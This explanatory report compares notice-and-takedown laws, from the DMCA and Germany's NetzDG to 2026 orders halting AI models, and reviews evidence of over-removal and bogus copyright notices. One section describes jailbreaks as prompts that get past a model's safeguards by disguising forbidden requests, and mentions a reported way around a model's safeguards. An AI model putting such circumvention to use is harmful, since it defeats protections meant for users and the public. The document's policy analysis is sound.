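# Fast takedown orders for AI outputs and models, judged by the record of notice-and-takedown laws

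## What a fast takedown order is and how it can go wrong

A fast takedown order is a legal demand that a company remove something from the internet, or stop offering it, within days or hours. Websites and social networks have received such demands since the late 1990s, first over copyright and later over hate speech, terrorist propaganda and intimate images. Under a 2025 US law, for example, a social network has 48 hours to remove an intimate picture after the person shown in it asks. Governments now direct such demands at artificial intelligence (AI) companies as well. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, an American AI company, to cut off every foreign national from its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic responded by switching both off for all its customers.

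### From complaint to reversal

The person in the picture, or someone they have authorised, makes the request. *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), by the Congressional Research Service, the research arm of Congress, explains that the law behind the request also covers deepfakes, which are realistic forgeries. The request needs a signature, contact details, enough information to locate the image, and a brief statement that the person believes in good faith that it was published without consent. The platform alone decides whether the request is valid, with no review by a judge or official, and the 48 hours run from when the request arrives.

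The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, can penalize a platform that ignores valid requests, using the same penalties it applies to deceptive business practices. The removal provisions, reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Notice and Removal of Nonconsensual Intimate Visual Depictions*, set no penalty for sending a false request. They also do not require the platform to notify the person who posted the picture or to hear an objection. If the picture was removed by mistake, the poster can appeal to the platform only if it has chosen to offer an appeals process.

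Before the order against Anthropic, a US company told senior officials that researchers knew a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's models, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then signed what export lawyers call an "is-informed" letter. Such a letter privately tells one company that it needs a licence for certain dealings, and the government does not publish it, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told a House committee that the decision had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to, S&P Global (2026) reported.

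The US government's letter directing Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 reached the company at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and took effect at once. It threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for disobedience, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. That omission bears on due process, the right to notice, reasons and a fair hearing when the state takes away liberty or property. A company that raises a false alarm with officials in good faith normally faces no penalty.

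Talks between the company and the department undid the order in stages. A second letter, on 26 June, lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of named organisations, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported. The controls ended on 30 June, and both models came back on 1 July, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The halt lasted nineteen days. The *time to reversal* is how long a mistaken removal or halt lasts before someone undoes it. Much of the damage depends on this, because a business that is only inconvenienced by an hour's interruption can lose customers over three weeks.

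### Private notices and public orders

A *takedown notice* is a private party's request that a platform remove specific material, backed by the threat of liability. A *removal order* is a public authority's binding command to remove specific material by a deadline. No public body has reviewed a notice before the platform receives it, so a moderator or software must judge whether the complaint is sound. With a removal order, an official has already made that judgement and the platform only carries it out.

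The best-known notice system is in US copyright law. A website that stores users' uploads could be sued over every pirated song among them. Section 512 of the copyright title of the U.S. Code, part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998, offers such a site a *safe harbour*, which protects it from liability for users' material only if it removes what it is notified of. The Congressional Research Service's *Safe Harbor for Online Service Providers Under Section 512(c)* describes this as a "grand bargain" between the entertainment and internet industries, in which websites need not look for infringement but must act once a copyright owner points to it. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 512 of Title 17* stresses that a provider may still ignore a notice if it is willing to give up the protection.

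Copyright law also lets the affected user object by sending a *counter-notice*, which can lead to the material being restored. The user must state, under penalty of perjury, a good-faith belief that the removal was a mistake, and must accept the jurisdiction of a federal court. The site then restores the material after ten to fourteen business days, unless the complainant has sued. So even if the user objects on the first day and faces no lawsuit, the material stays offline for about two weeks. The complainant swears to less, because the perjury clause in a takedown notice covers only the sender's authority to act for the copyright owner. A sender who knowingly misrepresents that material is infringing can owe damages, but one who makes an honest mistake is not liable for them.

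Removal orders put more of the work on the state. The European Union's 2021 regulation on terrorist content gives a platform one hour to comply, but the authority must first supply the exact web address, detailed reasons and information on how to appeal. If the order comes from another member state, the authority in the platform's home country may review it, and must decide within 72 hours if the platform or user asks it to. If it finds a serious or manifest breach of the regulation or of fundamental rights, the order lapses and the platform must reinstate the material immediately. India's three-hour limit, in force since 20 February 2026, starts when a court or competent authority flags the material, according to Onmanorama's *India tightens rules on AI content, orders 3-hour takedown of flagged posts* (2026). Hogan Lovells' *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown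 for illegal content* (2026) notes that the amendments that set this limit also bring AI-generated material expressly within the rules.

Either system can fail in two ways. *Over-removal* means taking down lawful material or halting a service that should have stayed up, as when a platform removes a reporter's footage of a bombing as terrorist propaganda. *Under-removal* means acting too late, or not at all, against material or a service that should have been stopped, as when a fake nude picture of a woman circulates for a week while moderators deliberate. Shorter deadlines reduce under-removal but leave less time to avoid over-removal.

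### The incentive to over-remove

Besides having little time to decide, platforms stand to lose much more by leaving up content that should come down than by removing content that should stay up. Suppose, using invented figures, that a platform receives a complaint about a video and thinks it only 10 percent likely that the complaint is justified. If the complaint is justified and the video stays up, the platform loses $10,000 in damages or fines. If the complaint is baseless and the video comes down, the platform loses perhaps $5 in goodwill from one annoyed user. Leaving the video up then costs the platform $1,000 on average, and removing it costs $4.50. The platform does best to remove the video, even though it believes that nine in ten such complaints are wrong. Leaving the video up would be cheaper only if the platform were more than 99.95 percent sure that the complaint was baseless.

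Checking the video first would not make financial sense for the platform either. If a competent review costs $100, the platform would be spending $100 to avoid an expected loss of $4.50. Short deadlines make review more expensive because somebody must be on duty at night and at weekends; under the European regulation, services exposed to terrorist content should be reachable at any time. The platform's calculation also leaves out the losses to the person who made the video and to everyone who wanted to see it, which a fair comparison of the two errors would have to include.

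Actual statutes come fairly close to this arrangement. US copyright law shields a site from any claim over a good-faith removal, even if the material turns out not to infringe. The TAKE IT DOWN Act has a similar shield, but it refers to removals based on facts from which the unlawful publication "is apparent", so it is arguable whether the shield covers a platform that deletes material without reviewing it. The law firm Latham & Watkins wrote that the Act's 48-hour removal duty encourages platforms to take "a somewhat aggressive approach".

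Legislators have known about this problem and have built in some counterweights. The copyright shield lapses for material that a site hosts for its users, unless the site tells the user about the removal and honours a proper counter-notice. Under the European regulation, member states must make sure that their penalties do not encourage the removal of material that is not terrorist content, and they may penalise a platform that fails to reinstate something after a successful challenge. But the regulation's heaviest fine, up to 4 percent of worldwide turnover, is for persistent failure to remove. Platforms also have commercial reasons for restraint, since users drift away from a service that keeps deleting their work. These counterweights weaken the incentive to remove too much but do not reverse it. Reasoning about incentives predicts only the direction of the error, so evidence is needed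 to show how often platforms give way to bad complaints.

An AI company that receives a shutdown order has different incentives. It loses its own product and revenue, so it has strong reason to object. The official's incentives are lopsided instead, because officials may be blamed for an attack that a model made possible but seldom face consequences for halting a harmless model. If the penalties are criminal and the order takes effect immediately, a company unsure how to comply will do more than the order requires and contest it afterwards.

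### What an order to an AI company can target

An authority can order an AI company to act on a single output, a kind of output, or a whole deployment. It can use an ordinary removal order to get one fake photograph taken off a website. To stop a chatbot from undressing people in photographs, it needs an *output order*, which requires an AI service to stop producing or showing a certain kind of output. A *deployment halt* takes a whole model or service offline, for everyone or for a class of users.

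Removing single items works fairly well on a social network because the network stores files. A deleted file is gone from that site until someone uploads it again, and software can compute a digital fingerprint of an image to catch exact duplicates. The TAKE IT DOWN Act requires reasonable efforts to remove "known identical copies", which relies on this kind of matching. Removed material still comes back, and the Copyright Office tells copyright owners that this may be because the user won reinstatement or because somebody posted another copy.

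A generative model computes each picture afresh from the user's request and its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. It usually adds some randomness and normally keeps no copy of the result. Deleting a picture does not change the weights, so the next user who types the same request will get a similar picture, different in its details, which a search for identical copies will miss. To stop the output from recurring, the company has to retrain the model, filter requests or answers, or withdraw the feature.

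Each remedy requires a judgement about a category of material. A filter that catches every sexualised image of a real person will also block some medical illustrations and paintings, and loosening it lets some abusive images through. Over-removal in an AI service therefore often takes the form of a refusal, and the user may never learn that an order caused it. Because an output order governs material that does not yet exist, it also raises the question of *prior restraint*, a government bar on expression before a court has found it unlawful.

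Lawmakers have begun to write these gradations into bills. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Representative Ted Lieu introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July, would have officials consider graduated measures: slowing a system down, disabling one capability, suspending the system, shutting it down, or moving the operations that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. Companies would also need the ability to suspend a single account. Such distinctions help only if the company can act on them. The letter to Anthropic ordered a halt for foreign nationals, but this became a halt for everyone because the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

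### Hosted models, open weights and jailbreaks

Whether anyone can halt a model depends on where it runs. A *hosted* model runs on computers that its developer or a cloud company controls. Users send requests and receive answers but never hold the weights, so the operator can change the filters overnight or switch the service off in minutes. The developer of an *open-weight* model publishes the weights for anyone to download. Thousands of people may run copies on their own machines, and with some technical skill they can remove the safeguards. An order can make the developer take down the download page and close its own hosted version, but it cannot recall the copies, so under-removal is inherent in any order against an open-weight model.

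The Kill Switch bill covers companies that offer a large AI system to others through a hosted service or similar connection and earn at least $500 million a year from it. Officials would have to consider how a developer releases its weights when they update the definitions each year, but the bill's central duty, to be able to stop the system, can be met only if someone still controls the machines.

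Hosted models are vulnerable to *jailbreaks*, prompts that get past a model's safeguards, for instance by disguising a forbidden request as a harmless task. Anthropic's statement of 12 June separates narrow jailbreaks, which extract some forbidden help in particular circumstances, from universal ones, which unlock a wide range of it. The company suspects that no developer can currently prevent them all. Anthropic had an obvious interest in making that argument, but it matters for the design of any order. If every safeguard sometimes fails, an operator ordered to ensure that a model never produces some output will be permanently in breach unless it withdraws the feature or the model. A more workable order would set a standard of effort or a tolerable failure rate. An official can conclude little from proof that one jailbreak exists without also knowing how much it unlocks and whether the same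 help is available elsewhere.

### The laws and orders side by side

The shortest deadlines for removing single items, one hour in Europe and three in India, apply when a public body has already judged the item. When the platform must judge, lawmakers have allowed a day or two or set no specific deadline. Orders against AI services do not follow this pattern. Officials have made some of them effective immediately and applied them to entire products.

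| Law or order | Who decides | Deadline | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| US copyright notices (DMCA, 1998) | Platform, on a copyright owner's notice | "Expeditiously", with no fixed number of hours | Specific material |
| Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG, 2017) | Platform, on a complaint | 24 hours for manifestly unlawful posts | Specific posts |
| EU terrorist-content regulation (2021) | National authority | 1 hour | Material at an exact web address |
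| India's amended IT Rules (2026) | Court or competent authority | 3 hours | Flagged material, including AI-made |
| US TAKE IT DOWN Act (2025) | Platform, on the depicted person's request | 48 hours | One image and known identical copies |
| Italy's order on ChatGPT (2023) | Data protection authority | Immediate | The service for users in Italy |
| Orders on the chatbot Grok (2026) | National regulators and ministries | Varied by country | Sexualised images, or the whole service in a country |
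| US order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (2026) | Commerce Secretary | Immediate | Two models, for all foreign nationals |
| AI Kill Switch Act (2026 bill) | Secretary of Homeland Security | None fixed in the bill | Anything from one account to a whole system |

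## Copyright notices under the US DMCA

Copyright owners have sent takedown notices under the DMCA since 1998, and researchers have studied its effects more closely than those of any other takedown law. The statute sets no deadline in hours, so if providers remove too much material under it, short deadlines cannot be the only cause.

### From notice to restoration

A valid notice has six parts. The sender must sign it, name the copyrighted work, identify the offending material and say where it is, give contact details, state a good-faith belief that neither the owner nor the law permits the use, and state that the notice is accurate and that the sender may act for the owner. The statute, which govinfo's *Title 17—Copyrights* reproduces, does not require any supporting evidence, such as a registration certificate, an identity document or a copy of the original work.

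A provider may disregard a notice that lacks essential information. But if the sender has at least named the work, located the material and given contact details, the provider must contact them or otherwise help fix the rest before treating the notice as void. Few providers want to argue over whether a notice is valid, because a court can award up to $150,000 for each work wilfully infringed.

A provider that receives a counter-notice must send the complainant a copy, which includes the user's name, address and telephone number. A blogger who has written about organised crime therefore has a good reason not to file one. But an unanswered notice can count as a "strike" against the user, and providers must have a policy of closing the accounts of repeat infringers.

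The duties to notify and to restore cover only material that a company hosts for a subscriber, so they don't apply to search engines, which link to other people's sites. A newspaper whose article is removed from Google's results has no statutory right to be notified or to have it restored by a given date, though Google does accept counter-notices. This matters because nearly all the public data on DMCA notices come from Google Search.

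### Why senders of false notices rarely pay

Section 512(f) lets victims of knowingly false notices claim damages and lawyers' fees. The leading case on it concerns a 29-second video that Stephanie Lenz posted on YouTube in February 2007, showing her toddler son dancing to Prince's "Let's Go Crazy". Universal Music sent a notice and YouTube took the video down. Lenz objected, got it back after about six weeks, and sued Universal. She argued that the clip was plainly *fair use*, the exception in US copyright law that allows some unlicensed copying, for instance for commentary or parody.

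In 2015 the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, which includes California, ruled that a copyright owner must consider fair use before sending a notice or risk liability. It also ruled that an owner who has considered it needs only an honest belief that the use is unlawful, even if that belief is unreasonable. An owner who considers fair use briefly and badly is therefore safe, and the victim has to prove what the sender was thinking. Lenz and Universal settled in 2018, eleven years after Lenz posted the video of her toddler dancing.

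Automattic, the company behind the blogging service WordPress.com, was one of the few victims of false notices to win. In 2015 a court awarded it and a student journalist about $25,000 against a man who never appeared in court and who had used a false notice to suppress an article quoting his press statement.

Even a victim who can prove the sender's state of mind can claim little beyond legal fees without showing lost income, and often does not know whom to sue, because Google does not check who senders are. The perjury clause covers one common fraud, posing as the copyright owner, because the sender is lying about authority. Prosecutors seem not to use it, however. *US copyright law has been weaponised to silence reporting around the world* (Waugh, 2026) quotes Courtney Radsch of the Open Markets Institute, a US think tank, who knew of no case of the penalties being enforced against people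 who target journalists. Google sued some abusers in 2023, but Search Engine Roundtable, a trade news site, reports that the problem has since grown.

### Reading a sample of 108 million requests

*Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2016) provides the fullest evidence on ordinary notices. The study began with confidential surveys and interviews of nearly three dozen online providers and notice senders. Most of the providers received a modest number of notices and still had people read them. Others received so many machine-generated notices that they had automated their own processing, and some had gone beyond what the law requires by installing filters or letting trusted copyright owners delete material directly.

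Providers told the interviewers that they leaned towards removal because no single user's upload was worth risking the company for. They rarely saw counter-notices. Many respondents thought the counter-notice procedure helped unscrupulous users, who do not mind making false statements, and exposed honest ones to legal risk. Copyright owners complained that pirate sites outside the United States ignored their notices, and that there was more infringement than they could send notices about.

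The authors then turned to Lumen, an archive of removal requests that companies submit voluntarily. Wendy Seltzer founded it in 2002 at what is now Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, according to the center's *Lumen* page. For May to October 2013, the archive held 288,675 copyright notices containing 108,331,663 requests, each usually aimed at one web address. The authors drew 1,826 requests at random. They and a team of law students read each request, opened the page it targeted, and compared that page with the work the sender claimed to own. The students followed a written handbook, and the authors spot-checked their work. In 26 percent of cases the reviewers could no longer examine the material, mostly because it was gone, so they assumed the sender was right.

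Every request in the sample appeared to come from an automated system. In 4.2 percent of them, the page had nothing to do with the named work. The British record industry's trade body reported a film called *The House of Usher* while looking for the singer Usher. An agent for the broadcaster HBO reported an episode of *New Girl* while protecting the HBO series *Girls*. Another HBO request, for *Real Time with Bill Maher*, pointed to the 280th page of results for "real estate agent". Scaled up, that is about 4.5 million misdirected requests in six months. Urban and colleagues give a range of 2 to 7 million, using the same margin of error of 2.29 percentage points for every share, which suits shares near one half. For a share this small, the usual formula gives a margin of about 0.9 points and a range of roughly 3.5 to 5.5 million.

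That figure measures bad notices, and not every bad notice removes lawful speech. More than two-thirds of the requests targeted file-sharing and file-search sites, and several of the mismatches involved pirated copies of another company's film or programme. Some senders also kept reporting links to sites that had closed many months before, which wasted effort but removed no speech. However, the assumption in favour of missing pages lowers the estimate. If the pages reviewers could not examine had contained mismatches at the same rate as the rest, the true share would be nearer 6 percent. Google had also withheld some of the requests it refused, which probably included many of the worst.

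The researchers found clear questions about the validity of a much larger group, 28.4 percent. The most common problem, in 15.4 percent of all requests, was that the notice did not properly identify the work or the material, often because the link led to a page listing dozens of files. Another 7.3 percent targeted material with a possible fair-use defence, and 2.3 percent concerned something other than copyright.

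Urban and her coauthors also sampled 1,732 requests to Google Image Search, sent mostly by individuals and small businesses without bots. Of these, 70.2 percent raised serious questions. One person had sent more than half the sample, and all of that person's requests were probably invalid. Excluding those requests, the share was still 36.8 percent, higher than for requests sent by bots. In a 2006 study of 876 notices from before automation, Urban and Laura Quilter had similarly found that 31 percent raised serious questions about the copyright claim and nearly 10 percent failed the formal requirements. People were no more careful than machines, but automation increased the number of mistakes one careless sender could make.

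### Does "questionable" mean wrongful?

Newspapers reported the study as finding that nearly 30 percent of takedowns were questionable, and defenders of copyright objected. Madigan and Hartline (2016), in *Separating Fact from Fiction in the Notice and Takedown Debate*, called the study a policy piece in disguise. Both worked at a George Mason University centre that favours strong intellectual property rights. Google had helped pay for the study's coding work, though Urban and colleagues say that no funder saw the results before publication.

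The critics' best point is about the word itself. A remix may be fair use, but not automatically, so a sender who reports one has not necessarily done anything wrong. A notice is also not wrongful just because its link leads to a long list of files. Urban and colleagues themselves wrote that such requests needed human review but were not categorically invalid. The 28.4 percent is best read as the share of requests that a careful reviewer would have stopped to check. The critics add that even the 4.2 percent includes pages that may have changed after the notice was sent.

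Madigan and Hartline are less convincing when they cite Google's compliance with 97.5 percent of requests as a sign that the notices were clear enough, because a company that removes almost anything on request will comply with bad notices too. The precision of a random sample depends almost entirely on its own size, so their complaint that 1,826 requests are a tiny part of 108 million also fails.

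They are right about coverage. Google Search received 99.8 percent of the requests, so the study provides almost no evidence about sites where users post their own work, such as YouTube and Facebook. Erickson and Kretschmer, copyright scholars who reviewed the research literature in 2021, partly fill this gap with an earlier study of 1,839 music-video parodies posted in 2012. Within four years 40.8 percent had disappeared, and copyright notices accounted for about a third of the removals. Many of those parodies should have qualified for an exception to copyright, although the figures do not show how many did.

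The critics also recognize a burden on copyright owners, who must start an expensive federal lawsuit or let the copying continue once a user sends a counter-notice. Urban and colleagues did not measure whether notices reduce piracy, or what their proposed reforms would cost. Those reforms included making senders swear to the substance of their claims, ending the wait before material is restored, and making it easier to win damages from senders of bogus notices.

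### Planted material and the laboratory

Reviewers of real notices have to judge who was right. In 2004, two European teams avoided this problem by posting lawful material and then complaining about it. Sjoera Nas, of the Dutch digital-rights group Bits of Freedom, put a long out-of-copyright text by the nineteenth-century writer Multatuli on the servers of ten Dutch internet providers. She then complained under an invented name, and seven of the ten removed the text.

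Christian Ahlert and colleagues at Oxford did the same with a passage from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Erickson and Kretschmer summarise the outcome as removal in nearly all cases, but the test was very small. The British provider took the passage down, while the American one first asked for the sworn statements that the DMCA requires, which the researchers could not supply without lying under oath. This modest formality can evidently stop complainants who are unwilling to commit perjury, but not those who are willing. Both tests are more than twenty years old and involved a handful of providers, although researchers in India later obtained similar results.

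Neither test explains why people seldom object when their lawful work is removed. Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec studied that question in a 2018 laboratory experiment, in which volunteers played providers and creators for money. Under rules resembling ordinary notice and takedown, Erickson and Kretschmer report, providers removed too much and creators tended not to dispute it. The experiment involved no risk of a lawsuit or exposure, so fear of either cannot explain the result. The likelier explanation is that objecting costs something and rarely works when the provider that made the mistake also decides the appeal.

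Fiala and Husovec then gave creators access to an outside body that could settle the dispute. Providers made fewer mistakes and creators earned more overall. The size of the effect may not carry over to bloggers facing a record company, because the participants were volunteers playing for small sums. The direction is plausible, though, because an outside appeal gives providers some reason to avoid wrongful removals.

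### Five billion requests a year

Google received 734 notices in the three and a half years to August 2005. In 2025 it processed more than five billion requests about its search results, or over 14 million a day, according to TorrentFreak's *A DMCA “Bot War”*. One company, Link-Busters, sent 3.2 billion of them on behalf of book publishers, mostly against "shadow libraries" that offer pirated books.

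Google removed about 54 percent of the addresses from its results. Another 35 percent were not in its index, and Google put them on a list to keep them from appearing later. Pirate sites keep opening copies of themselves at new addresses, and the bots try to report these before Google indexes them. A further 8 percent repeated earlier requests. Google took no action on about 3 percent, or some 150 million addresses. Excluding duplicates and pages that were not in its index, Google granted roughly 95 percent of requests.

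Most of those removals were probably correct. TorrentFreak rates Link-Busters as accurate because it targets a small group of notorious sites, and Google says that the vast majority of its removals come from senders with a good record. Copyright notices can also speed up removal. In an audit of the social network X, they got intimate images removed within about a day, while reports of non-consensual nudity got none removed.

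Human reviewers cannot do much of this work. Waugh reports an estimate, from research that Radsch cites, that 100 reviewers at Google face more than a million requests a day. Each would have to handle more than 10,000, or about one every three seconds of an eight-hour shift. Google does refuse requests that it recognises as improper, and gives the example of a company that wanted to hide an employee's blog posts about unfair treatment. But Search Engine Journal's *Google’s DMCA Removal System Is Being Exploited To Erase Real Pages* notes that the law does not oblige Google to decide whether a claim is valid. Google acknowledges that it cannot always verify a request or warn a site's owner first.

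A random sample is poorly suited to finding deliberate abuse on this scale. News sites made up about 0.1 percent of the targets in Urban and colleagues' main sample, or around two requests. Investigators have learned far more by searching Lumen for suspicious patterns, which shows how abusers operate but doesn't measure how common abuse is. By mid-2025, the archive held about 43 million notices covering almost 10 billion web addresses, according to Bellingcat's *Lumen* guide.

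### Fake claimants and laundered reputations

The standard way to abuse DMCA notices is to copy an unwelcome article onto another website, backdate the copy, and report the original as infringing. The *Wall Street Journal* found hundreds of instances in 2020, according to Harvard Law School's *Shine On*. Leaked files later showed that Eliminalia, a Spanish reputation-management firm, had worked for scammers, spyware companies and convicted criminals who wanted to hide information about themselves, according to Lumen.

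Dan Neidle, a British tax lawyer, encountered the same trick after criticising a public relations firm on his website. Tax Policy Associates' *The invisible campaign to censor the internet* (2024) describes how two companies that he believes do not exist claimed to own his article. Both notices used the odd phrase "completely infringing", so he searched Lumen for it and found 180 notices with identical text from companies calling themselves variations of "Media Corporation". The notices targeted reports about a solicitor struck off for misleading a court, allegations of sexual misconduct, and court records in Texas and Utah. Neidle got his article restored with a counter-notice. The people who would benefit from a removal had not necessarily ordered it. The solicitor and his law firms denied any part in the notices, and Neidle believed them.

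More cases followed in 2024. Lumen's staff described what looked like a coordinated campaign against articles about a Russian Olympic athlete, and another wave of unrelated claims that affected local news sites. EDMO's *Whitewashing the web* reports that when Maltese researchers searched for coverage of a hospital scandal that September, Google displayed notes that it had removed some results. 404 Media's *Copyright Abuse Is Getting Luigi Mangione Merch Removed From the Internet* reports that in December unidentifiable claimants got shopping sites to remove T-shirts about Mangione, the man accused of killing a health-insurance executive.

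A 2025 campaign of bogus copyright notices shows that a successful objection may achieve little. The journalism group Investigate Europe and its partners had linked a gambling company, Soft2bet, to more than 100 blacklisted betting sites. Peigné (2025) reported in *Frivolous Google copyright claims ‘censor’ Investigate Europe gambling exposé* that more than 50 bogus notices followed. In 39 of them, the sender posed as Investigate Europe and accused its partners, or others who quoted the findings, of copying. Articles by partners in Malta, Poland, Greece and Estonia dropped out of Google's results, though Investigate Europe's own version never did. The partners won their counter-notices, but new complaints then arrived. Soft2bet did not answer questions about whether it knew of the notices.

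Competitors also use takedown notices. Search Engine Roundtable reports that, according to Pedro Dias, who once worked on search quality at Google, the owner of a removed page loses at least two weeks, and an attacker can stretch this to months by filing several notices against the same page. The video-editing company Kapwing lost 317 pages from Google's results after a complaint that its software broke YouTube's copy protection. It got them restored with a counter-notice, but traffic fell 30 percent in the week they were gone, according to Kapwing's *Google removed our website from search because it uses youtube-dl*. On Fiverr, a marketplace for freelancers, sellers offer DMCA takedowns for as little as 20 euros each.

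Google catches most crude attempts. Lumen's researchers identified 33,988 fraudulent notices sent between 2019 and 2022, and only about 300 (under one percent) succeeded, according to Masson, a law student who wrote about them for the IPilogue blog. That may still be enough for a sender who pays nothing per attempt. Dias told Waugh that an attacker who files 1,000 claims and gets ten through has won.

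Artificial intelligence makes notices even easier to produce, though it is hard to say by how much. In June 2026 Google received notices, apparently from the football federation FIFA, requesting that it delist pirate sites. TorrentFreak's *AI-Generated ‘FIFA World Cup’ DMCA Notices Ask Google to Delist Pirate Sites* (2026) identified them as machine-written. A machine-written notice may still be accurate, and Neidle's fraudsters had managed with a template.

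Software that decides what to report can do more harm than software that writes the complaint. In February 2026 the online game shop Steam removed the independent game Allumeria after a notice on behalf of Microsoft alleged that the game used material from Minecraft. Techdirt's *Microsoft’s AI-Powered Copyright Bots Fucked Up And Got An Innocent Game Delisted* blamed an AI enforcement service, while Kotaku (2026) said it was unclear whether a person was involved. An executive at Minecraft's studio promised to investigate, and the game was back about twelve hours later.

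### One notice from filing to restoration

On 25 March 2026, *Press Gazette*, a British trade publication for journalists, published an investigation into Clickout Media. Its reporters found that the company was buying news websites and using their good standing with Google to promote online casinos, a practice that search specialists call "parasite SEO". The trade site Search Engine Land published a follow-up the next day.

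Within the next four days, somebody sent Google a copyright notice against each article. Lumen lists the sender of the notice against *Press Gazette* only as a private entity at "US Hub". The notice accused the journalists of copying "our entire content word for word, including all images", and named a 2024 article from the technology site The Verge as the original. The Verge had not complained. A reviewer who opened both pages would have seen that the articles were different. Techdirt's *Someone Filed a Bogus DMCA Notice to Kill a Story* compared the text to a chatbot's attempt at an angry legal letter. Google removed both articles from its results.

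Google did not tell *Press Gazette* about the removal, which the publication learned of from search specialists who were following the story. On Monday 30 March, *Press Gazette* reported the removal in *Press Gazette exposé of parasite SEO firm removed from Google results* (Ponsford, 2026) and asked Google for an explanation. PPC Land's *Google reinstates articles exposing Clickout Media after bogus DMCA takedowns* confirms that both articles were back by the next day. Nobody has established who sent the notices.

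The investigation was missing for at most five days, but most people who would have looked for it would probably have done so in that time. Because of the publicity, *Press Gazette* also avoided the ordinary procedure. If it had sent a counter-notice on 30 March, the usual wait of ten to fourteen business days would have brought the article back between 13 and 17 April. A small business with no newspaper to publicise its case could expect to wait that long, provided it noticed the removal.

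Three months later, Google removed a second *Press Gazette* story from its search results. The story, published in late June, reported that Clickout Media had filled three football websites with error-strewn stories by invented AI reporters. A sender calling itself DRF Corp claimed, in much the same words as the March notice, that the article copied a Reddit post about casinos. *Spurious copyright claim sees second Press Gazette story removed from Google search* (Ponsford, 2026) reported the removal on 30 June, and the article was back by 2 July. By then DRF had filed more than 10,000 other requests.

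## Germany's 24-hour removal rule (NetzDG)

Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) gave large social networks 24 hours to delete "manifestly unlawful" posts after a complaint, a fixed deadline of the kind US copyright law lacks. The rule applied from January 2018 until 2024. Critics cite it as the classic case of a deadline that makes platforms delete lawful speech, while supporters see evidence that legal pressure on platforms reduces hatred online and even violence offline.

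### Complaints, deadlines and fines

More than a million refugees entered Germany in 2015 and 2016, and attacks on them multiplied. Justice Minister Heiko Maas pressed the platforms to enforce existing German law, but government-organized monitoring in 2016 and 2017 suggested that they did so very unevenly. Monitors reported 200 illegal posts to each company. YouTube removed 90 percent, Facebook 39 percent and Twitter 1 percent, according to the Counter Extremism Project's *NetzDG 2.0* (2020).

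Parliament passed NetzDG in 2017. The law created no new speech crimes (Heldt, 2019, *Reading between the lines and the numbers*). It listed 22 existing offences, including incitement to hatred, defamation and calls for violence, and required social networks with more than two million users in Germany to act on complaints about them. Messaging services and news sites were exempt. Platforms had 24 hours to remove "manifestly" unlawful posts, meaning those that could be recognised as unlawful without an in-depth examination. They normally had seven days for other unlawful posts, but could take longer if the case depended on disputed facts or if they referred it to a recognised independent body.

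The maximum fine was €50 million, but the authorities could penalise only systematic failures, such as a broken complaint procedure or faulty reporting, not a single wrong decision. By September 2021 only one fine had become final, as Andres and Slivko note in *Combating Online Hate Speech* (2021). Facebook paid €5 million for errors in a report, not for leaving illegal posts online.

The law set no fine for deleting a lawful post, and until a 2021 amendment it gave the post's author no right of appeal. The amendment let either the author or the complainant ask within two weeks for a second review by someone who had not taken part in the first decision.

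The European Union's Digital Services Act became fully applicable in February 2024, and Germany repealed most of NetzDG that May. The European law has no 24-hour rule, and France's Constitutional Council had already struck down a French attempt to copy Germany's. Platforms must handle complaints promptly and carefully, give users reasons for removals and hear their objections. Users can also take a dispute to a certified outside body, similar to the one that reduced mistakes in Fiala and Husovec's laboratory experiment.

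### What the transparency reports counted

Platforms that received more than 100 complaints a year had to publish figures every six months. In the first period, January to June 2018, Twitter removed 10.8 percent of the posts users reported under the law and Facebook removed 21.2 percent. These rates are low if fear of fines was driving the companies to delete nearly everything reported. Google, by comparison, refuses very few copyright removal requests.

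A removal rate does not show how many decisions were right. A platform that removes 10 percent of the posts reported to it may be judging every complaint correctly if nine in ten come from people who are merely annoyed, but it is ignoring the law if most complaints are justified. The reports did not include the posts, so nobody outside the companies could tell which was closer to the truth.

The number of complaints was also hard to interpret. In those six months Twitter counted 264,818, YouTube 214,827 and Facebook, the largest of the three, only 886. Heldt traced the gap to the design of the forms. Twitter and YouTube offered a NetzDG option in the menu beside each post, while Facebook put its form behind a link near the company's legal information and warned users that a false statement could be punishable. In the first half of 2023 Facebook received 124,597 complaints, about 140 times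 its earlier count. It removed or blocked content in response to 13.1 percent of them, and YouTube did so for 16 percent of its 193,131.

Most moderation also happened outside this procedure. After a complaint, all three companies first checked the post against their own worldwide rules and deleted it everywhere if it broke them. If the post passed, they checked it against German criminal law, and if it broke that law, they hid it only from users in Germany. The complaint figures did not include posts that a company found and deleted before anyone complained.

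In half a year in 2023, YouTube removed about 31,000 items in response to NetzDG complaints, or 16 percent of the complaints it received. In the first three months of that year, Google removed 193,673 YouTube videos uploaded from Germany. The two counts cover different things, since a NetzDG complaint could concern a comment or a video uploaded abroad. But YouTube was removing roughly twelve times as much material per month without NetzDG complaints as with them.

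### Over-removal through the platforms' own rules

*Das NetzDG in der praktischen Anwendung* (Liesching, Funke and colleagues, 2021), the most detailed legal evaluation of the question, argues that if companies had rewritten their own rules to avoid German fines, the complaint figures would look modest even as the companies removed lawful posts under those rules. No public or private body commissioned the study. The government had published a broadly favourable evaluation in 2020, but conceded in it that it lacked the data to judge individual removal decisions.

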